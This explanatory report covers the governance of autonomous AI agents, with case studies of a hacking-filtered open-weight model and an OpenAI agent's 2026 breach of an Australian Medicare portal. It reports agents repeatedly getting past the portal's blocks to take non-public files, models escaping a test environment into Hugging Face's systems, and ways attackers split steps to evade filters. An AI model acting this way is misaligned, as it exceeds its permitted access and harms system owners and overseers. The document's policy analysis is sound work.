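# Why regulating AI autonomy is difficult: dual-use capability, human checking and economic pressure

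## What it means to regulate the autonomy of AI systems

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, using software tools and acting on other computer systems. Its autonomy is how much it may decide and do without a person approving it first. By March 2025 the leading AI companies had released agents that typed, clicked and scrolled through web pages to order groceries and book flights. Kolt (2025), in *Challenges in Governing AI Agents*, warned that the same ability to act could be used for fraud and cyberattacks. Governments now have to decide how much agents may do unsupervised, who must watch them, and who pays when something goes wrong.

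### One office task

Suppose an employee returns from a business trip and asks a chatbot to claim their travel expenses. The chatbot can explain the company's rules and draft the wording of the claim, but it only produces text. The employee still has to find the receipts, open the expenses system, fill in the form and submit it.

An agent given the same instruction searches the employee's mailbox for receipts, reads off the dates and amounts, logs in to the expenses system, enters each item, attaches the files and submits the claim. If a receipt is missing, it may write to the hotel for a copy. The employer then pays the claim without anyone having handled the form. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* lists automated expense claims among the typical deployments of agents, along with sorting customer-support requests.

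An AI agent and a chatbot may use the same model. The difference is the software around the model, which turns its output into searches, clicks and commands and feeds the results back. Office software has automated chores for decades, but it followed rules that people had written. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, point out that agents built on language models can respond differently to the same input, so it is hard to predict which actions an agent will take.

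### Degrees of autonomy

The employee could have kept more of the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. It distinguishes five levels, each named after the user's role. The right-hand column applies these levels to the expense claim.

| Level and user's role | Who decides | The expense claim |
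|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The employee fills in the form and asks the agent to read a receipt |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The agent gathers receipts while the employee enters the items |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | The agent prepares the claim and asks which project should bear the cost |
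| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or before consequential steps | The agent asks for a yes before it submits |
| 5. Observer | The agent decides everything; the user can watch or switch it off | The agent submits, and the employee can read the log |

Feng and colleagues illustrate levels of autonomy with a request for help understanding the economic effects of generative AI in the United States, keeping the model, tools and request the same at every level. At level 1, the user chooses what to read and the agent suggests search terms. At level 5, the agent finds the literature, downloads data, runs the analysis and delivers a finished report. The model is equally capable at both levels. Capability is what a system can do, and autonomy is what someone has set it up to do alone. An employer can therefore add or remove the approval step before "submit" without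 changing the model. In practice, autonomy tends to increase with capability, since there is little benefit in removing approval steps from an agent that keeps failing.

An agent's access to tools is separate from its autonomy. A program with only a calculator can run all day unsupervised, and an agent with access to email, files and the web can stop to ask a person at every step. Feng and colleagues therefore see two ways to govern an agent, by controlling what it can access and by controlling how long it runs without a person.

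Scales of this kind are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and cites the levels of driving automation as a case where a scale has anchored regulation. No scale for AI agents has that standing yet. According to the law firm Ashurst, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, set out its own five steps in March 2026: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. The DRCF uses "operator" for an agent that handles a bounded piece of work from end to end, while Feng and colleagues use it for the human at the lowest level of their scale. A law that attached duties to "operator level" would have to specify which scale it meant.

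### Where a rule can apply

A rule can apply at five points: when an organisation trains a model, when it releases the model, when a business deploys an agent built on it, each time a person uses the agent, and after the agent has done harm.

Rules on training and release bind the developer, the organisation that trains the model (called the "provider" in EU law). The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on providers of the largest general-purpose models. These models are trained for many tasks, and others build agents and other products on them. Release rules can require tests or disclosures before anyone outside the company gets access. They matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

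At deployment, the duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use in its own service or business. Here that is the employer, who decides which systems the agent may open and which claims need a signature. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. An organisation stays responsible for obeying the law however autonomous its agent is, according to *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI*, a summary of the regulators' earlier work by the law firm A&O Shearman. A rule on each use binds the user, who gives the task and receives the result. It might require the employee to read the claim before it is sent.

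After an AI agent causes harm, a court may consider whether its user, its developer or an intermediary is liable. In 2025, Kolt listed as unsettled whether an agent's actions bind its user in contract and how to divide liability for damage among the three parties. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, December 2026) still found essential gaps, especially for developers.

The timing of a rule involves a trade-off. A rule on training has to cover only a small number of developers, but its drafters must guess what people will do with the model. A liability rule can be applied to known facts, but only after harm has occurred, and the evidence may be spread across several companies.

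### Three obstacles

Many of the skills that make AI agents useful are dual-use capabilities, meaning that they can serve both harmless and harmful ends. An agent that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a criminal break in. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of risk management, uses a comparison with firearms to explain why such skills are hard to regulate. When harm depends on how a technology is used, controls on the technology itself are hard to enact and may target the wrong thing. Controls on its use require the authorities to watch far more people, and conflict with personal liberties.

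Many proposed safeguards rely on human oversight, which is a person's ability to understand, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. But people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Feng and colleagues warn that at level 4, a user who has approved fifty sound requests may approve the next one without reading it. They call this rubber stamping, and add that an agent with aims of its own could exploit it. Lowering autonomy does not necessarily prevent this. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, notes a risk of over-reliance even at the first level of another published scale. Some work is also too fast or too complex for even an attentive person to review.

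Regulators learn and act more slowly than developers, and commercial pressure and competition discourage restraint. Kolt and a team of researchers documented 67 agents from public material and correspondence with developers. Fewer than 20 per cent of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10 per cent reported an external safety evaluation. The DRCF's members wrote to ministers in November 2026 about firms bringing personal agents to market, and Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open". The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all backed a slower pace in September 2026, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Each company could have slowed down alone, but it would have fallen behind the others.

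### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that when a technology is new and society can still steer it, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow", in the words Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The technology is by then entrenched, because businesses and customers have arranged their affairs around it and will defend it. For example, an employer who has dismissed the clerks who checked expense claims will object to a law that requires checking.

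The pacing problem is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the rules for it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats it as making Collingridge's dilemma worse. While regulators take time to learn about a technology, it keeps changing. According to Digital Watch, the DRCF's two highest levels of autonomy were still largely theoretical in the spring of 2026. Later that year, the regulators wrote to ministers about agents for the general public.

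Regulation can catch up with a technology already in wide use, as it did with cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recalls that millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments began to clean them up. Civil aviation and nuclear power became safe even though engineers could not foresee every failure. Those industries had a limited number of facilities, competent operators and hardly any political opposition to strict safety, so they could build in several layers of safeguards. AI agents fit this pattern badly. The article puts AI among the weakly defined technologies, where a single name covers activities with very different risks and small technical changes can put a system outside a poorly drawn legal boundary. It also counts catching up as success only if the damage in the meantime is not sudden or irreversible.

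Another objection is that regulation is slow because of institutional choices, which could be changed. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) proposes laws that provide for collecting data on their effects and come up for revision when, for example, reported incidents pass a set number. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) names dysfunctional government as one cause of the gap between technology and regulation. AEI's *The value of waiting* goes further and defends delay. It uses the concept of a financial option, which has value because its holder can wait and see, to argue that legislators often do better to let problems emerge before acting.

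The objection is partly right. Legislatures could write laws that are easier to revise. But a law that adjusts in response to incident reports depends on information that the companies hold. Waiting also makes sense only if acting later remains easy, which Collingridge doubted.

### Counting actions instead of computation

Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that the law should limit autonomy directly to reduce the risks of human extinction and irreversible catastrophe. Regulation usually relies instead on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Osogami accepts training compute as a fair predictor for ordinary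 language models, but an agent gains much of its power after training, from the computation it does while planning and reasoning. Counting that computation instead works poorly because an agent can store results from one run and use them in another, several parties can run the same agent in parallel, and an agent that keeps learning blurs the line between training and use.

Osogami proposes limiting the number of actions an agent may take before it must consult a person. Developers can exclude plainly dangerous actions so that each remaining action is harmless in normal conditions. The remaining danger comes from long combinations of actions. Suppose experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk. A sequence of T actions is only one step longer, so the regulator treats its risk as acceptably low and sets the limit at T. Before the limit can rise again, someone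 has to show that sequences of T actions also carry very low risk. Developers or deployers would file with the authority the list of permitted actions, the limit and how they measure it, and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe. This would slow the growth of autonomy, as Osogami intends.

Limiting the number of actions an agent can take in sequence is appealing because an agent can record its own actions, whereas no one can observe the whole state of the world it acts on. But it is hard to define a single action. Filing an expense claim could count as one action, a dozen exchanges between programs, or several hundred clicks and keystrokes. Osogami suggests counting only steps with a tangible outside effect and leaves the definition to developers and deployers, who want their agents to be useful. A company that wants more autonomy for its agent has just as much reason to choose a coarse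 unit, so the regulator would have to police the unit as well as the limit. The number of actions is also only a rough guide to danger, since a single payment can empty an account while a thousand look-ups may do no harm. Osogami grants that a longer sequence need not be riskier, but argues that more steps create more ways to do harm, because "usefulness and risk often scale together".

Steps are even harder to count when several agents work together. Osogami would add up their joint actions, but has no solution for agents that combine by chance. It is also unclear how to make an agent stop reliably at its limit, and legal penalties are the only remedy for deliberate evasion. Even with a perfect count, the task would return after T steps to a human, who may approve the work without checking it.

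Feng and colleagues propose a different measurement, in which an outside body would run an agent on test tasks with no help, add human involvement step by step until the agent succeeds, and certify the level it had reached. This measures how much help an agent needs, which depends partly on its capability, but an agent that could manage alone may still come with approval steps. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, judge many existing evaluation practices poorly suited to systems that act over time. Firms are already asking UK regulators for rules tied to levels of autonomy, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026), but nobody yet has a dependable way to apply such rules.

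### The eight cases

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, tests whether a developer can remove a dangerous skill from a general-purpose model and keep the useful ones. The breach of an Australian Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent shows how a government learns of an incident. Lawyers' filings with invented citations test a duty on users to check what AI gives them. Coding agents test whether human approval still works when agents work faster than people can review. Automated trading shows how far limits built into a market can replace human checks. The EU AI Act shows how a law applies to agents that were not yet in wide use when it was written. Anthropic's share sale tests a developer's restraint under commercial pressure. The contest in the United States tests what state laws, federal bills and voluntary commitments (company promises that no court can enforce as law)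 can each achieve.

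## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hacking skill from a general-purpose model

On 23 October 2026 Moonshot, an AI developer in Beijing, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model that is especially strong at coding and long agent tasks. To weaken the model's hacking skill, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. In Moonshot's comparison, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks on a hacking test, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

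### One skill with two uses

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do what its makers never intended. Suppose a program sets aside space for a name of up to 100 letters but never checks the length. A longer name spills into memory that the program uses for something else. An engineer who wants to repair this and a criminal who wants to break in both have to read the code, notice the missing check, work out which input would reach the flaw, and run the program to see whether it crashes. The engineer then adds the check, while the criminal looks for an exploit, which is an input that makes the program run the criminal's commands instead of crashing.

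Defenders write exploits too. The maintainers of a large program may have to sort through hundreds of reported crashes, most of them harmless, and a working exploit is the best proof that a crash is dangerous. Companies also hire specialists to break into their systems and report how they did it.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control of the program (tier 5). Starting from roughly 7,000 points in the code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached tier 3 only once. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this and attributes the ability to general improvements in areas such as coding and reasoning.

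A good programmer has to foresee what a program will do with strange input, trace a failure to its cause, and keep trying when the first repair does not work. A model that learns to do these things on ordinary software can also do them on software it is attacking. A model that could not spot a missing length check would be a poor programmer. As Moonshot scaled up the later stages of K3.1 Pro's training, the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily, according to the launch announcement recounted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

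### What Moonshot removed

K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training. Most of the added training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes this reinforcement learning as covering hundreds of fields at once. Moonshot traced the growth in hacking skill to security-related text in the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

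Moonshot used its own hacking test. According to Maier, the test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and Node.js, which many websites run on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, with protections against attack switched on. To solve a task, the model had to make the program run code that the model had chosen, within three attempts. The test therefore measures the ability to exploit a known flaw more than the ability to discover a new one.

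The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, which doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The filtered version still scored 47.7 points more than K3, compared with 57.2 points more for the unfiltered version, so it kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Some of that improvement probably came from the general coding tasks that Moonshot kept. And because K3.1 Pro started as K3, cuts to the later training could not remove skills K3 already had. A developer could filter more aggressively, but would soon have to remove material on debugging, memory and operating systems that ordinary programmers need.

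K3.1 Pro's scores on ordinary coding tests show no obvious damage from the filtering. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets coding agents realistic tasks, it scored 65.7 per cent, against 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's test of long coding projects it scored 61.2 per cent, up from 55.95 per cent for K3. Measuring the effect of the filtering would require a comparison with the unfiltered version, since the extra training could have hidden a modest loss.

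AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as wanting to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company was not trying to make the model harmless, and 81 per cent was acceptable by its standard because it judged the best closed models to be stronger. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so anyone who wanted a better hacking model could already download one. But this standard loosens over time, since it lets Moonshot release a stronger model whenever another developer does, however dangerous that level of skill is.

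Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison between filtered and unfiltered versions of their models. A regulator could require this fairly easily, since the developer has to train the filtered version anyway and the extra work is training and testing the unfiltered one. That could still be expensive for the largest models, and developers who choose their own tests could pick ones that make their results look good.

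### What changed on 4 November

For the first twelve days, people could use K3.1 Pro only through Moonshot's apps and its programming interface. Moonshot could refuse a request, close an account or add a safeguard overnight. On 4 November it published the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. Moonshot no longer has this control over the copies that people have downloaded.

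K3.1 Pro was close to the best model available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the strongest open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. The lag was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights were released. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because K3.1 Pro was still the strongest open-weight model.

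Open-weight models have trailed by more in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months when GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, was the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skill. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the gap at four to seven months.

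AISI then tested K3.1 Pro itself and published the results on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The institute builds simulated company networks and has a model try to break in and reach a set goal without human help. It compared K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026 to which Anthropic restricts access because of its hacking skill. On a small corporate network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest network. The results show that the models are roughly equal, but with so few attempts they give little evidence of which is better.

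K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and the testers did not have to trick or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, so AISI cautions that the results do not show either model could break into a well-defended network. Still, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected customers only, a model with similar hacking skill was available to everyone, even though its developer had deliberately reduced that skill.

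K3.1 Pro did not extend the frontier of hacking skill, so the test results were consistent with Moonshot's own aim. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, solved the institute's hardest network in every completed run. However, K3.1 Pro's release made available, without any conditions, a level of skill that Anthropic had considered too risky for general release.

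Once a model's weights are public, filtering is harder to undo than other safeguards. A user who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing requests and can run it without the developer's monitoring software. But to add knowledge that the model never learned, the user has to collect the missing material and train the model on it. However, security textbooks and practice exercises are easy to find, so a well-funded group could probably do this. Filtering is more likely to stop people who lack the money or skill.

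The model's size also limits who can run it on their own hardware. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. Most users will therefore rent computers or buy access from a hosting company. A law could require those companies, for example, to identify their customers or respond to reports of abuse, but it would not cover foreign hosts or groups with their own servers.

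China's draft export controls from October 2026 sort technologies by what they do. They would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. That distinction works for specialised products, but a general-purpose model such as K3.1 Pro may be able to write malware and find vulnerabilities, as well as build websites and analyse company accounts. Its developer publishes all of these abilities in the same set of files.

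### Refusing requests

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can try to stop misuse one request at a time. It can train the model to refuse, and it can add a classifier, a separate program that blocks requests and replies it flags as dangerous. Developers do not always do this well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when British and American government testers examined K3 in July 2026, it helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing.

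*Section 3* summarizes the cyber chapter of the system card for Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. It says Anthropic sorts security requests into three groups. Prohibited uses have almost no legitimate purpose. High-risk dual use, such as writing exploits, has some harmless purposes but could do serious damage. Ordinary dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities, is mostly harmless. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk requests. The line between high-risk and ordinary dual use roughly separates criminals' work from engineers', but blocking most high-risk requests would also hinder defenders who need an exploit to prove that a flaw matters.

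Even a very accurate filter blocks many innocent people, because attackers are rare. In a made-up example, a developer receives 1,000,000 security requests, each from a different person, and 1,000 of them are malicious. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the others.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
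| Blocked | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Answered | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |

The filter blocks 950 attackers and 19,980 legitimate users, so fewer than one in twenty of the people it blocks are attackers. To raise that share to at least half, the filter could wrongly block no more than about 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, one-twentieth of the rate in the example. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the filter more lenient, but then more attackers get through.

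The 95 per cent figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because a blocked attacker can rephrase the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. In practice the attempts are not independent, and a developer can close an account after the third or fourth attempt, though this works only if opening a new account is difficult.

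Anthropic has accepted a high rate of false alarms. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", and that the company is still trying to reduce how often they wrongly block people who are only writing secure code. Competition makes this hard to sustain, because a programmer whose work Claude keeps blocking can switch to a model that blocks less. Since November, the alternatives have included a free model that refused no requests in AISI's tests.

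### Harmless steps towards a harmful goal

A filter works best when a single request reveals its purpose. This happens less often with agents, because they divide a project into many small actions. Suppose someone asks an agent to list a company's internet-facing servers, note which software they run, look up the known flaws in that software, and check which servers still have them. Each step is routine, and a security consultant hired by the company would ask for the same ones. Only the company's permission distinguishes the consultant from an attacker, and the filter has no access to the contract that grants it.

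An attacker can make the purpose even harder to detect by dividing the steps among several accounts or several developers' models, so that each developer sees only some of them. The user may not even have to plan the steps, since an agent with a broad goal chooses the intermediate ones itself. A filter that read only the user's instruction would miss those steps, so the developer also has to monitor the agent's actions over hours or days and judge their combined purpose in time to intervene before the last one.

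In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic could discover it because the attackers were using a model that Anthropic hosted. If they had run downloaded weights on their own computers, no developer would have had records to examine.

### Vetted access

If a developer cannot tell from a request who is asking, it can check the person instead. Anthropic (2026) began doing this in April with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In August it made the successor, Mythos 5, available through its security product and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to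 more defenders*, 2026).

Since October, Anthropic has run a single programme with three levels of access. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), from a Korean developer forum, sets out the conditions. Defense Access covers monitoring, responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software, and individual researchers can apply. Red Team Access covers attempts to break into systems with the owner's permission, and only organisations can get it. Specialized Access is the highest level. At each higher level, Anthropic blocks less but requires more proof of identity and stronger security. All participants must let Anthropic keep their data, which should help it to reconstruct a project whose individual steps looked harmless.

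Vetting users reduces false alarms. If half of the legitimate users in the invented example passed the checks and were exempted from the filter, the number wrongly blocked would fall from 19,980 to 9,990. The filter would still stop 950 attackers, provided no attacker had passed the checks.

That condition is hard to meet. A criminal can steal a vetted user's login, and an employee of a vetted company can misuse their own. Anthropic is requiring users at the lowest level to adopt phishing-resistant logins by 15 December. Vetting also favours established organisations. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them, and a hospital in a country where Anthropic does little business may never apply. A vetting system also lets a private company decide who counts as a defender, although a government could set the criteria or hear appeals.

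Governments can also intervene, as long as the developer controls the model. Martin reports that in June 2026 the United States used its export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. Anthropic could carry out that order, but nobody could have restricted access to K3.1 Pro in the same way after 4 November.

### Evidence that the danger is overstated

Sceptics argue that a high test score may not mean much in practice. Their best evidence comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. A model can answer exam questions about laboratory work and still be little help to a beginner doing it.

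Developers have since judged their newer models to be more dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as reaching the company's lower risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. These assessments do not contradict Hong and colleagues, who tested models more than a year older. They also measured what people achieved, whereas a threshold decision is a company's judgement of what its model might make possible. Another trial with current models would be more informative than either.

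The biology result doesn't apply well to hacking, because the novices had to handle materials themselves and a model could only advise them. In hacking, an agent can do the whole task itself, see immediately whether an attempt worked, and try again for a few dollars, so its user may need very little skill.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a separate sceptical argument about hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and its release led to no catastrophe. This is a fair reply to the most alarming predictions of spring 2026. But OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on its own computers and could watch how people used it, which a developer cannot do with an open-weight model. AI hacking can also do harm without causing a catastrophe. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence and so has an interest in the threat, points to the espionage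 campaign and to the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's network.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Moonshot defends open weights partly by arguing that they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody reviews. If AI helps defenders more than it helps attackers, spreading hacking skill widely makes everyone safer, and restrictions such as filtering and vetting do harm.

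Defenders have real advantages. They have the source code and can search it before anyone else sees it, and one repair can protect every user. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to add 271 fixes to its April 2026 release, more than twenty times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. The fixes are real, though the page is marketing. It quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

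Mozilla is an unusually favourable case, though, because it has engineers who can judge each reported flaw and it can send a new version to its users within weeks. The Glasswing partners were a wider group of defenders that included some of the richest technology companies in the world. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) writes that by October these partners had found many vulnerabilities but "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Finding flaws had become easier than ever, but the work that follows, beginning with verifying them, had not kept pace.

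Defenders have to repair every flaw and get the repairs installed, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw. Publishing a repair can also help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. Moonshot's test measured this situation, using vulnerabilities that were already public. A model that can turn 81 per cent of such disclosures into working exploits shortens the time everyone else has to install the repair. A browser that updates itself may be safe within days, but a water plant's control system may run for years without an update because installing one means stopping the plant.

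So the claim holds for organisations that can repair software quickly, but there is little evidence for it elsewhere. The balance also depends on who gets a new skill first. AISI regards the lag of open-weight models as advance notice, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects them to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. Vetted access lets defenders use those abilities in the meantime. To benefit, they need people who can check and install repairs as well as a model that finds flaws. Anthropic's October programme therefore offers on-site engineers to those who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks, and free scans to open-source projects.

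## OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare portal: how a government learned of an incident

Filters, refusals and vetted access all guard against people who want to misuse a model. In June 2026, though, an OpenAI agent that was looking up spending on medicines got into non-public parts of an Australian government website without being asked to. The government found out almost twelve weeks later, from an email that OpenAI had sent to a public inbox. The direct harm was small, but the incident raises difficult legal questions because no person intended the access and no Australian law appears to have obliged OpenAI to report it.

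### A question about skin medicines

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, publishes spending figures through a statistics portal. On 18 June, OpenAI's research team set an internal model to work on public medicine spending, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the transcript of Anthony Albanese's first statement on the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI later specified that the agent was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

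While looking for the figures, the agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body, and then turned to the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that this happened at about four or five in the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent kept trying other routes until one worked, and it retrieved both public and non-public files.

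The model was experimental and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It got into the portal through persistence, which is also part of what makes an agent useful. A human researcher would probably have responded to the refusals by emailing Services Australia for the figures.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI's review

OpenAI did not notice what had happened until another incident made it look back. In July it was running several models through ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. The models were supposed to solve the tasks inside a closed test environment, but they got out and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI, as quoted by Paubox, said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and were not trying to cause wider harm. SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*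 reported that the company announced the intrusion in a statement on its website.

A rule that applied only to tests of dangerous skills would cover the Hugging Face intrusion in July, when the models had been told to hack but did it in the wrong place. It would miss the Medicare intrusion in June, because the agent had only been asked to look something up, a task any office worker might have given it.

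After July, OpenAI reviewed its earlier records, spanning "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare incident. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma, a security researcher, who said that if a laboratory with OpenAI's resources could not see its own agent probing someone else's system in real time, other organisations should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

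OpenAI also found activity at three other Australian bodies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of OpenAI's account, a model obtained internal settings and logs from a public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales. Agents retrieved settings and aggregate survey statistics from a Victorian health reporting system. They also obtained statistics from the Institute of Health and Welfare that appear to have been public, but failed to get past its access controls.

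By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The models used in those months may have been unusually prone to misbehaving, or OpenAI may have searched those months most closely. An outsider cannot tell which, because the number of known cases depends on where and how thoroughly the developer looks.

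### Ninety-seven days

At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The email had five paragraphs and ended with "Best". OpenAI had used AI to help write it, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites.

Services Australia's cybersecurity team checked that inbox once a day. The team found the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began checking the claim on Monday. On Tuesday the team confirmed that the portal had a flaw, and Services Australia told the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cyber defence. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety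 Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Albanese announced it in New York on the evening of 23 September (24 September in Australia).

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August (at the latest) | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the public inbox | 83 |
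| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Signals Directorate's cyber centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

The email came 83 days after the breach, in either country's time. Bot Mutiny counts 84 because it uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and for at least 29 it knew and did not tell Australia. The government then took 14 days to tell the public.

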